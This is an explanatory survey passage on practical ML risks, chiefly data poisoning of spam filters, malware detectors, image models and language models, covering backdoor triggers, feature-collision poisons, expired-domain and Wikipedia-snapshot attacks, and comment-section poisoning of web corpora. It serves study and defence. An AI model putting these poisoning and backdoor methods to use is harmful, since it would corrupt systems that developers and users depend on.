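# Practical risks of deployed machine learning: data poisoning, training-data inference, poor interpretability and bias

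## What a deployed classifier does and where it can go wrong

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote by hand. One very common product is the classifier, a model that gives an input (an email, a photograph, a card payment) a score and compares the score with a threshold to assign a label such as "spam" or "match". Mail providers, antivirus companies, social networks, banks and police forces all run classifiers.

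Researchers have studied four problems with such models for years. Attackers can poison a model by changing or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as they want. Outsiders can extract information about the training data from a finished model. People who have to answer for a model's decision often cannot find out what led to it. A model's errors can also affect some groups of people more than others. Researchers call these risks short-term because they arise with systems already in use.

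### Training a mail filter

The developers of a mail filter begin with a training set of messages that people have labelled 1 for spam or 0 for legitimate. They turn each message into a list of numbers called features. One feature might be the number of typical spam words in the message, and another might be the number of links.

The filter then needs a formula that turns features into a score. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, start with logistic regression. It gives every feature x a weight w, multiplies the two, adds up the results together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

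z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A positive weight makes its feature count as evidence of spam, a negative weight as evidence against. The score reads as a probability, so 0.9 stands for a 90% chance that the message is spam. (Textbooks call b the "bias term", which has nothing to do with bias against groups of people.)

Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training finds them with the help of a loss, a number that measures how far the score is from the label. For a spam message the loss is −ln(score), for a legitimate one −ln(1 − score). A score of 0.70 therefore costs 0.36 if the message really is spam and 1.2 if it is not. To lower the loss, the computer uses gradient descent: for each weight it works out the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if the weight went up a little, and moves the weight a small step the other way. In logistic regression the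 slope is simple enough to do on paper:

slope for w = (score − label) × x

Jurafsky and Martin work through one training step with a film review, and the same numbers can be used for an email. Suppose the first training message is spam, with three spam words and two links, and all the weights start at 0. Then z is 0, the score is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The slopes are −1.5 for spam words, −1.0 for links and −0.5 for the constant. With a step size of 0.1, the new values are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The same message now scores 0.67, and its loss drops to 0.40. The second message is a legitimate newsletter with no spam words and two links. It scores 0.56, which is too high, so the correction lowers the weight on links from 0.10 to about −0.01. The weight on spam words stays at 0.15, so spam words still raise the score, while links now barely affect it.

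The weights depend heavily on the labels. If somebody had labelled the first message legitimate, every slope would have had the opposite sign, and the weights would have become −0.15, −0.10 and −0.05.

A real training run repeats such steps over thousands or millions of examples. The loss of a logistic regression has a single lowest point, which gradient descent finds, but larger models have no such guarantee. A neural network is essentially many logistic regressions arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs used as the next layer's features. Developers used to design features themselves, but a neural network learns them during training. This saves a great deal of human effort, but it also means that nobody knows in advance what a given feature stands for.

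A large language model is a classifier too. Its input is the text so far, its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and it gives each token a probability of coming next. The loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text itself supplies the right answer, so developers can train on any text they collect without labeling it.

### From score to action

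A classifier's score has no effect until the operator chooses a threshold and ties an action to it. The textbook threshold is 0.5. An operator who is especially worried about losing real mail will set it higher, which reduces false alarms but lets more spam through. Microsoft acknowledges in *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds*, a guide for administrators of its mail server, that content filtering "isn't an exact science". It advises them to keep adjusting the threshold, because a badly chosen one either quarantines legitimate messages or lets offensive spam reach the inbox.

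Microsoft's cloud mail service sorts suspect messages into spam, high-confidence spam, phishing, high-confidence phishing and bulk mail. For most of these verdicts, an administrator can choose whether the message goes to the junk folder, goes to quarantine or is deleted without notice. High-confidence phishing always goes to quarantine, and the recipient can at most request its release. A false alarm may therefore mean only that the recipient has to check the junk folder, or it may mean that an invoice never arrives.

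Spammers change their wording, so a filter that isn't updated gets worse. Microsoft keeps training its filter on known threats and on feedback from administrators and from users of Outlook.com, its consumer mail service. When users object to how the filter sorted their mail, their objections help shape the next version.

### Error rates, precision and the base rate

Evaluating a spam filter involves four quantities. The true positive rate is the share of spam that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam. The base rate is the share of spam among all the mail the filter examines, and it does not depend on what the filter flags.

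A spam filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, can fall when spam becomes rarer, even if the filter's error rates stay the same. For example, a filter might have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of 10,000 messages are spam, it flags 900 of them and 90 of the 9,000 legitimate messages, so its precision is 900 out of 990, or 91%. If only 10 of the 10,000 are spam, it flags 9 of them and about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate messages, so its precision is 9 out of 109, or 8%.

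*PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset and benchmark of phishing websites, includes the general formula, with r for the base rate:

precision = (TPR × r) / (TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r))

The derivative of precision with respect to the base rate r is TPR × FPR divided by the square of the denominator. This is positive for any filter that catches some spam and raises some false alarms, so precision falls whenever the base rate does.

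In the example, overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter gets right, rises from 98.1% to 99.0% even though precision falls sharply. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the second batch, which is why Jurafsky and Martin advise against using accuracy when the thing to find is rare.

A base rate of one in a thousand is less contrived than it may look for email, most of which is spam, because the filter that reads the text rarely runs first. On Microsoft's mail server, other checks remove most of the blatant junk before the content filter runs. If those earlier checks improve, the content filter's precision can drop even though nobody has changed it.

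Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, measured the two error rates for filters that people install. They sent spam and ordinary text messages to phones running three filtering apps on default settings, and also trained a model of their own. About half of the test messages were spam. The precision columns below were calculated by applying the formula to the measured rates.

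| Filter | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision if half is spam | Precision if 5% is spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 92.0% | 4.1% | 96% | 54% |
| SMS Shield | 72.6% | 7.9% | 90% | 33% |
| VeroSMS | 76.4% | 13.0% | 85% | 24% |
| Model trained by Salman and colleagues | 98.7% | 0.8% | 99% | 86% |

Assuming that 5% of texts are spam is harsh. Salman and colleagues cite 13.4% spam in an older collection of users' texts and an estimate of up to 35% worldwide. Even at 13.4%, slightly more than half of VeroSMS's flags would be wrong. The home-made model looks far better, but it had the advantage of training on messages from the same collection as the test messages. An earlier version, before extra training against disguised spam, also caught 910 of 913 fraudulent texts from a separate collection. That collection contains no legitimate messages, so the test could not measure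 false alarms, which lower precision.

### Where the four risks sit

For two days in April 2025 Microsoft's mail service flagged legitimate messages from Adobe as spam. The company blamed a machine-learning model, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*: the messages looked too much like spam. The next day a Microsoft model began to do the same to mail from Gmail accounts, as BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) relates, and the repair took until early May. Neither account mentions an attacker. (Learned models are not the only culprits. When Exchange Online quarantined legitimate mail as phishing in February 2026, Microsoft's explanation, in Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026), was that its changing criteria for suspicious messages had caught harmless links.)

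These episodes were defects, as are poor interpretability and bias, which cause harm without anyone intending it. Data poisoning and training-data inference are deliberate attacks. This difference affects the remedy, because a defect doesn't change while engineers look for it, but an attacker studies the fix and tries something else.

An attacker can poison a classifier through its training data. If a spam filter retrains on users' reports, an attacker with enough accounts can report spam as legitimate and push the weights in the wrong direction, as the flipped label did in the worked step. A subtler attacker plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a message contains a chosen trigger. Honest users can also mislabel messages, for instance by reporting a newsletter as spam after signing up for it, so bad training data does not by itself prove an attack.

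Training-data inference happens at the query interface, where the finished model responds to inputs. Someone who submits messages and watches the scores may be able to tell whether a particular message was in the training set. Researchers call this membership inference. It matters most when the training set consists of other people's private mail.

Poor interpretability becomes apparent when someone reviews a decision, for example because a company's invoices keep landing in junk folders. A logistic regression decision can be explained as a sum of contributions. After the first training step in the example, z for the spam message was 0.70, with 0.45 from spam words, 0.20 from links and 0.05 from the constant. A neural network has no such short list of named contributions.

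Bias can enter at almost any point, including the choice of training messages, the people who label them, the features and the threshold. It can also come from settings that involve no learning. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators treat every message in a given language or from a given country as spam, although the option is off by default. The outcome to look for is group disparity, a difference in error rates between groups of people, which an overall rate can conceal. A false positive rate of 1% could consist of 0.5% for nine tenths of senders and 5.5% for the remaining tenth.

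### Access, and the official vocabulary

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can read its internal parameters, such as the weights. Spammers who open an account and mail themselves test messages have limited black-box access, since they see only which folder each message lands in. Some interfaces also return the score, which gives an attacker more information. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it.

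The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the common official vocabulary for attacks in a document numbered AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, such as the mail filter, from generative ones, such as chatbots. It classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems it lists three goals. An availability breakdown keeps users from getting reliable service, an integrity violation makes the model produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data. Poisoning can serve either of the first two goals, and membership inference is a privacy compromise. The taxonomy also covers evasion, in which a spammer, without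 altering the model, rewrites a message until it gets past the filter.

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker more strictly than everyday usage does, as one who knows everything about the system, including the training data. They call the cases between white-box and black-box grey-box. Someone who has downloaded the weights but has never seen the training data is therefore a grey-box attacker. Their taxonomy also excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, so it does not cover the Adobe episode.

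According to the guidance, which is voluntary, the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no formal security proofs comparable to those that modern cryptography often relies on. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, until a new attack defeats them. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter.

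## How poisoned data changes what a classifier learns

A poisoner never touches a model's weights. Training settles on whatever weights give the lowest loss on the data, so the attacker looks for data whose lowest-loss weights are the ones the attacker wants. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

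choose D_p to maximise A(V, θ*)

where θ* = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

The second line describes the victim's ordinary training on D ∪ D_p, which combines the clean training data D with the poison D_p. L is the training loss, θ represents the model's parameters, and θ* represents their values after training. The first line is the attacker's objective. V is a set of inputs that the attacker cares about, and A measures how well the trained model's behaviour on them serves the attacker. The attacker can choose only D_p, usually within limits such as a maximum number of examples.

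Most types of poisoning differ in what goes into V, which can be ordinary traffic, a single file, every file of one kind, or every file with a planted trigger. A could also reward unfairness towards a group, or leakage of training data. Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because in principle the attacker has to retrain the model to test each candidate D_p, and much of the research consists of shortcuts around this.

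### A boundary that moves

Suppose a malware filter reduces each file to one number and blocks any file whose number is above a boundary. It sets the boundary midway between the average for benign training files and the average for malicious ones. The 100 benign files average 2 and the malicious files average 8, so the boundary is 5.

An attacker now adds ten files to the training set, each with the value 24 and the label "benign". The benign average becomes (100 × 2 + 10 × 24) / 110 = 4, and the boundary moves to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. A malicious file at 5.8, which the filter used to block, now passes. Here θ* is the boundary's position and V is that one file.

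These ten files are easy to detect because their value is three times that of the average malicious file. Even the poisoned filter would block them, and a defender who removes outliers would find them at once. An attacker who uses less conspicuous files needs more of them. Pulling the benign average to 4 takes 100 files with a value of 6, or 200 with a value of 5.

### Lowering accuracy overall

Some attackers want the classifier to fail on everything. A spammer, for example, can gain from a filter that blocks legitimate mail, because a user who keeps losing mail will eventually turn the filter off.

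In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried this on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before some smoothing, the score is

word score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

where S and H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and s and h are how many of each contain the word. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The victim labels them as spam, quite correctly, and every word in them starts to look more like a sign of spam.

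Dictionary emails change the scores of rare words most. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and "escrow" occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam messages, which gives it a score of 0.09. Adding 101 dictionary emails raises that score to 0.83. The same emails raise the score of a common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages only from 0.33 to 0.35.

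In a test with 10,000 training messages, 101 attack emails built from 90,000 common words in Usenet discussion groups made the spam filter SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Emails built from a standard English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings. The attacker needs to know little beyond the victim's language, and controls only the body text of some emails on which the victim will train. The attack emails make up about 1% of the messages, but they are so long that this percentage understates how much text they add. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

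Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated how to make poisoned examples more damaging instead of relying on large numbers of them. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws its boundary with as wide a margin as possible between the classes, so the examples at or inside the margin determine where the boundary goes. They trained such classifiers on only 100 images to tell apart two handwritten digits, for instance 7 and 1. They then copied an image of a 7, labelled it 1, and calculated which small changes to its pixels would most increase the error on a separate set of images. They made those changes, updated the classifier and repeated these steps. The boundary shifts smoothly as the poisoned image changes, so they could use a formula to find the best direction for each change instead of trying every possibility.

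In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, this single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, considerably more than the mislabelled image did before they optimised it. During optimisation, the lower stroke of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. However, one image in 100 affects a classifier far more than one in a million, and results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew the learning algorithm and all the training data. Biggio and colleagues concede that this is generally unrealistic, but suggest that an attacker could collect similar data instead.

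Attacks of this type make the new model much worse, so an operator who tests it on trusted data before deploying it should notice the damage.

### Attacks on one chosen input

An attacker who wants one particular input misclassified can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam emails that contain the names of the rival, its products and its employees. Once the filter has trained on these emails, it is more likely to classify the rival's bid as spam.

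They tested this on 20 legitimate emails, one at a time, with a training set of 5,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email and sent 300 attack emails, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as spam or "unsure". This attacker needs the same control over the training data as the dictionary attacker, but has to know roughly what a future message will contain rather than only a language.

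Anyone who can influence labels can cause a model to misclassify a target input more directly, by submitting many near-copies of it with the wrong label. The model then learns the wrong label for inputs very similar to the target but still classifies others correctly.

### Poisoning with correct labels

Checking labels carefully does not always prevent poisoning. The attack emails against SpamBayes were spam, and the victim correctly labelled them as spam. Poisoned images can even look entirely ordinary.

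The last layer of a neural network works only with an image's learned features, and two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. Ali Shafahi and colleagues exploited this in *Poison Frogs* (2018). The attacker picks a target t, say a photo of an aeroplane that the model should call a frog, and an ordinary photo b of a frog. The attacker then searches for the image x that minimises

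‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here φ is the part of the network that computes features, and the double bars measure distance. The first term is small when x has features like the aeroplane's, the second term is small when x still looks like the frog photo, and β sets the balance between them. A reviewer who sees x correctly labels it "frog". But x is close to the aeroplane in feature space, so a model trained to label x "frog" will tend to label the aeroplane "frog" too, even though the attacker never alters the target photo. Researchers call this a feature collision.

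Tiny changes can move an image this far because it has so many pixels. Suppose a feature is the sum of 1,000 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.0038, which nobody would see, raises the feature by 3.8. On the number line of the malware example, that moves a genuinely benign item from 2 to 5.8.

Under the midway rule, it would take 73 such items to move the boundary past 5.8. A network's last layer works with many features at once and can adjust to individual examples much more closely, so Shafahi and colleagues needed only one poison image when the victim retrained just the last layer of a ready-made network. When the victim trained the whole network, they needed about 50 poison images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, because φ changed during training and could separate the frog and the aeroplane again. The attacker has to know the target,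 know the feature extractor or have a good imitation of it, and control a few training images, but does not need to control any labels.

### Attacks on a subpopulation

An attacker can also target a group of inputs, rather than a single input or all of them. A ransomware gang, for example, may want a classifier to pass its whole malware family, including versions it hasn't written yet. The gang has to get examples with the family's shared properties into the training set under the wrong label, but it doesn't need to know exactly what the future files will be.

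The midway rule cannot be attacked this way, because a single boundary that lets one family through also lets through every other file with the same value. The attack requires a model with enough features to treat the family separately. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment on a malware detector that used logistic regression. With a contamination rate of 15%, which is high for this field, the detector missed more than 80% of the chosen kind of malware, and its detection of other malware hardly changed. The attack lets through one kind of malware, and the summary gives no sign of a trigger that would work on other files, although it uses the term "backdoor".

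### Backdoors

A backdoor lets the attacker choose later which inputs the model will misclassify. The standard early demonstration is *BadNets* (2017) by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. They added a small sticker to pictures of stop signs, changed the labels to "speed limit", and trained a street-sign classifier on these along with normal pictures. The classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but classified stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. The backdoor survived when they retrained the network for another task, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

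In the main *BadNets* scenario, the victim pays an outside company to train the model, and that company is the attacker. The attacker controls everything except the victim's own test data, and a backdoored model performs well on those data because they do not contain the trigger. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, doubt that this scenario fits antivirus companies, which prefer to control their own training. But these companies buy training files in bulk from platforms where anyone can submit programs. The platforms run several antivirus engines on each file, and the engines' verdicts become the labels.

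An attacker therefore can't just label malware as benign. In the attack by Severi and colleagues, the attacker instead puts the trigger, a combination of values for a few features of the file such as its size or timestamp, into harmless programs. The engines correctly label these programs benign, and the attacker waits for companies to train on them. Later the attacker puts the same trigger into malware. To find where the model was easiest to mislead, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a tool for explaining decisions that estimates how much each feature pushes a model's score towards "malware" or "benign".

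The attack was tested on 600,000 labelled Windows files with 2,351 features each. The table gives results for a detector built from decision trees. Before the attack, the detector caught all the malware used in this measurement.

| What the attacker knows and can change | Poison in training set | Triggered malware still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the model, can change any feature | 1% | under 3% |
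| Has only a substitute model, can change any feature | 1% | about 18% |
| Can only query the model, can change 17 features | 1% | about 45% |
| Has only a substitute model and a fifth of the data, can change 17 features | 1% | about 89% |
| Same as the row above | 4% | about 60% |

The 17 features matter because a real file has to keep working after it is altered, and Severi and colleagues built a tool that could set them on arbitrary Windows programs without breaking them. The first row is therefore a worst case for the defender, and the last two are closer to what an outsider could do. There, at 1% poison (6,000 files), the detector let through only about one triggered file in nine. The strongest attack lowered the detector's accuracy on clean files by less than 0.1% on average, so routine testing would not have revealed it.

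The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training set. In experiments on language models, about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor regardless of how large the training set was.

### Malware research in 2025 and 2026

Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not influence the antivirus engines' labels. The most important recent change is that researchers no longer assume this.

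Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, made antivirus engines mislabel harmless Android apps. They added a file that the engines recognise as malicious, in one case 22 bytes long, to an app's resource folder. The app behaved as before, but about 20 engines on average flagged it. The machine-learning detectors they studied don't read that folder, so the features they used stayed the same while the app's label changed to "malware". On a dataset of 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training set worsened detection by 15% at settings with few false alarms. To get one chosen harmless app blocked, they needed to poison 0.015% of the training data, a handful of modified copies.

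This attack depends on knowing which folder the detector ignores, and it can only make harmless software look malicious. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Antivirus engines often look for specific byte patterns, while learned detectors mostly respond to broader properties of a file. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while leaving those broader properties almost the same. Yang and colleagues find the decisive bytes by overwriting part of a malicious file, checking whether the engine still flags it, and halving the search range each time. This takes about 20 queries per position in a file of up to a megabyte. Overwriting those bytes makes malware look benign to the engine, and copying such patterns into a harmless program makes it look malicious.

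They then trained eight detectors of very different designs on labels from 13 real antivirus engines. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the 60 original, unmodified targets when each target had 100 poisoned variants, and 56% when each had five. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detectors and only has to be able to submit files and see the engines' verdicts, which is a much weaker requirement than any in the table above.

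The reported amount of poison, 0.06% of the training set, is for one target, and the total for all 60 targets is 3.7%. The experiment also assumes that the victim collects every poisoned file. In a smaller test on VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 engines on files anyone can upload, modified harmless programs went from no detections to 26 on average. Dataset builders commonly label a file malicious at about ten. Modified malware fell from 52 detections to 29, which is still too many for a benign label. The evidence that an attacker could get harmless software blocked is therefore fairly strong. An attacker might also be able to smuggle malware past a detector through VirusTotal's labels, but Yang and colleagues have not demonstrated this.

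Other recent work refines the older backdoor attack in which poisoned files keep their correct labels. *RAMP* (2026) looks for the harmless programs best suited to carry the trigger. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how the choice of trigger values affects both the attack's success and the defender's chance of finding the poison. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) extends the target to drift detectors, which warn an operator when incoming files no longer resemble the training data. An attacker gains much less from fooling the classifier if the attack sets off that warning.

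### Documented attempts on real systems

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of poisoning, but it may not have been poisoned. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and it was supposed to learn from its conversations. According to Fortune (2016), pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, drew it into offensive conversations, and within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down. Peter Lee of Microsoft spoke of a coordinated attack and a "critical oversight", but did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed, as PCWorld reported, that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it both repeated the phrases and learned them. The incident was poisoning if the phrases entered Tay's training data and came up again with other users, but if Tay only repeated them, users had misused a feature without changing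 what it had learned. Cinà and colleagues list Tay as a case of poisoning in practice, but Microsoft hasn't published enough to confirm this.

The campaigns against Gmail are a clearer case. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports from inside Google that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any worked. These were attempts at poisoning in the strict sense, because the spammers meant the false reports to become training labels and shift the classifier's boundary. He also classes a flood of one-star ratings for CNN's app as data poisoning, but it doesn't fit the strict definition, because the ratings lowered the app's rank directly, without a model having to learn from them.

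AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that researchers at the security company McAfee found many mutated versions of one ransomware file on VirusTotal. Some would not run but still received the ransomware family's label. Such files could contaminate a training set, but the entry's account of the discovery does not identify a model that made errors because of them.

On 7 March 2013, poisoned data led Microsoft's antivirus software to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware (Jia and Batchelder, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*). The false detections affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took eight hours to correct them. The day before, someone had submitted hundreds of specially made clean files. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) explains that these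 files contained fragments of antivirus signatures, the patterns engines use to recognise malware. Microsoft's automated system misclassified the files as disguised malware and generated a new signature from their clean code, which then matched legitimate programs.

Whether this was strictly poisoning depends on what counts as learning. The faulty step produced a signature, and the slides do not describe a statistical model whose weights shifted. But the system derived a detection rule from examples an attacker supplied, and Vassilev and colleagues count the 2006 attacks on worm-signature generators as poisoning for the same reason.

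The trick is also very close to the one in *Trust Under Siege*, which says it is, to its knowledge, the first paper to identify attackers who want antivirus engines to raise an alarm. Twelve years earlier, someone had been doing this to Microsoft, also by hiding fragments in the resource sections of clean files and using VirusTotal. The 2013 case gives some support to the assumption that victims will collect the poisoned files. Many antivirus vendors passed the crafted files on to one another, and two from a later batch turned up in the test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products.

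## Poisoning language models through web data

The 2013 attack on Microsoft worked because the company's antivirus system generated signatures from files that strangers had submitted. Language models are trained on far more material from strangers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token using billions or trillions of tokens of text. Most of this text comes from the public web, and there is too much of it for people to read. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller, selected datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

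To poison a language model through the web, an attacker has to get text into its pretraining data, and the text's effect has to last through post-training.

### Ways into the training data

Most early poisoning research assumed that attackers could modify the training set and did not address how they would get access. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed this out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and looked for ways an attacker could actually do it.

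Carlini and colleagues found a way to poison models through the image datasets that researchers share. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, many of these datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the pictures downloads them from those addresses. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys a lapsed domain decides what later downloaders receive. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, far more than an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of their attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted.

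They also bought a few of the lapsed domains, served an error message instead of pictures, and logged the requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Developers usually train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, rather than on the live site. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but the copying software went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and insert a falsehood just before. The copy would then contain the falsehood even if editors quickly removed it from the live site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the 2023 work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

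Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers before publishing details. Six of the ten image datasets they had examined now follow their advice on integrity checks and include a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a downloader can tell whether it has changed. Three large datasets released after the warning still lacked such fingerprints. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick and found none.

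Attackers could also target the post-training data. Developers often buy example conversations from outside contractors, and an attacker could get hired as one. Souly and colleagues mention this kind of attack but note that researchers have studied its feasibility much less.

An attacker can also bypass the developer by altering a model with published weights and offering the altered copy for download. According to the Taiwanese TechNews report *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned such a model in about an hour for less than $100. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false biomedical facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Editing weights directly isn't strictly data poisoning, since no training data change. It also affects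 only the people who use the altered copy, whereas poison in a web corpus can reach every model trained on it.

### From a comment box to the corpus

An attacker can use comment sections to put text on thousands of unrelated websites that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this text would end up in a training set. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in open training sets, and replaced existing comments with test comments of about 38 words, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the training corpus of the openly documented Olmo 3 models.

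The last column of the table starts from 190,000 pages picked at random and applies each measured rate in turn.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | about 250 |

Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%. The filtering step has three stages of its own. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition pass 28.8% of the pages, language checks pass 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier passes 47.1% of what remains, so about 5.5% survive all three. These filters judge whole pages, so a planted comment is usually kept or removed along with the article above it. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better (7.2% survived), and when Graf and colleagues had a language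 model revise the comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival did not rise significantly.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than the whole of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure assumes an attacker who comments on every page in the archive that allows it. It is more useful to calculate how many pages an attacker would have to try to poison 250 documents, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. An automated commenting program could try the roughly 190,000 pages required (250 divided by 0.0013), only about 6,500 of which would have anywhere to comment.

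The estimate could be too high or too low. In a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account, and an attacker who used only those would have to try about 820,000 random pages. An attacker who can recognise suitable pages in advance would need far fewer tries. Spam protection that isn't visible in a page's code would block some posts, and other developers' filters may be stricter or laxer than Dolma 3's.

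A bigger uncertainty is whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents. The poisoned documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 38-word comment has perhaps 50. Graf and colleagues did not test whether so little text would be enough.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues put four types of poison through such a rewrite:

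- Random characters after a trigger, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents.
- Repeated questions, meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions, survived in 1.0%.
- Harmful answers, meant to teach a model to comply with dangerous requests when it sees a trigger, survived in 70%, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.
- Claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%.

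Rewriting the text thus removes most backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but it does little against false statements in good English, because an accurate paraphrase preserves the false claim.

Advertisements fail at the extraction stage, though they seem an even easier way to place text on other people's pages. When a crawler saves a page, the advertising slot is normally empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisement among more than a million slots. They also loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, but most of the advertisements then appeared inside frames from another site, which text extraction doesn't read. The little text it did extract came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

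### How many documents a backdoor takes

In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, that means billions of poisoned tokens, so attacks on large models looked impractical. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the size of the model and the amount of clean data.

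They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. For each set-up, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

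The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To see whether a model had learned this, Souly and colleagues let it continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and follows directly from the loss:

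perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

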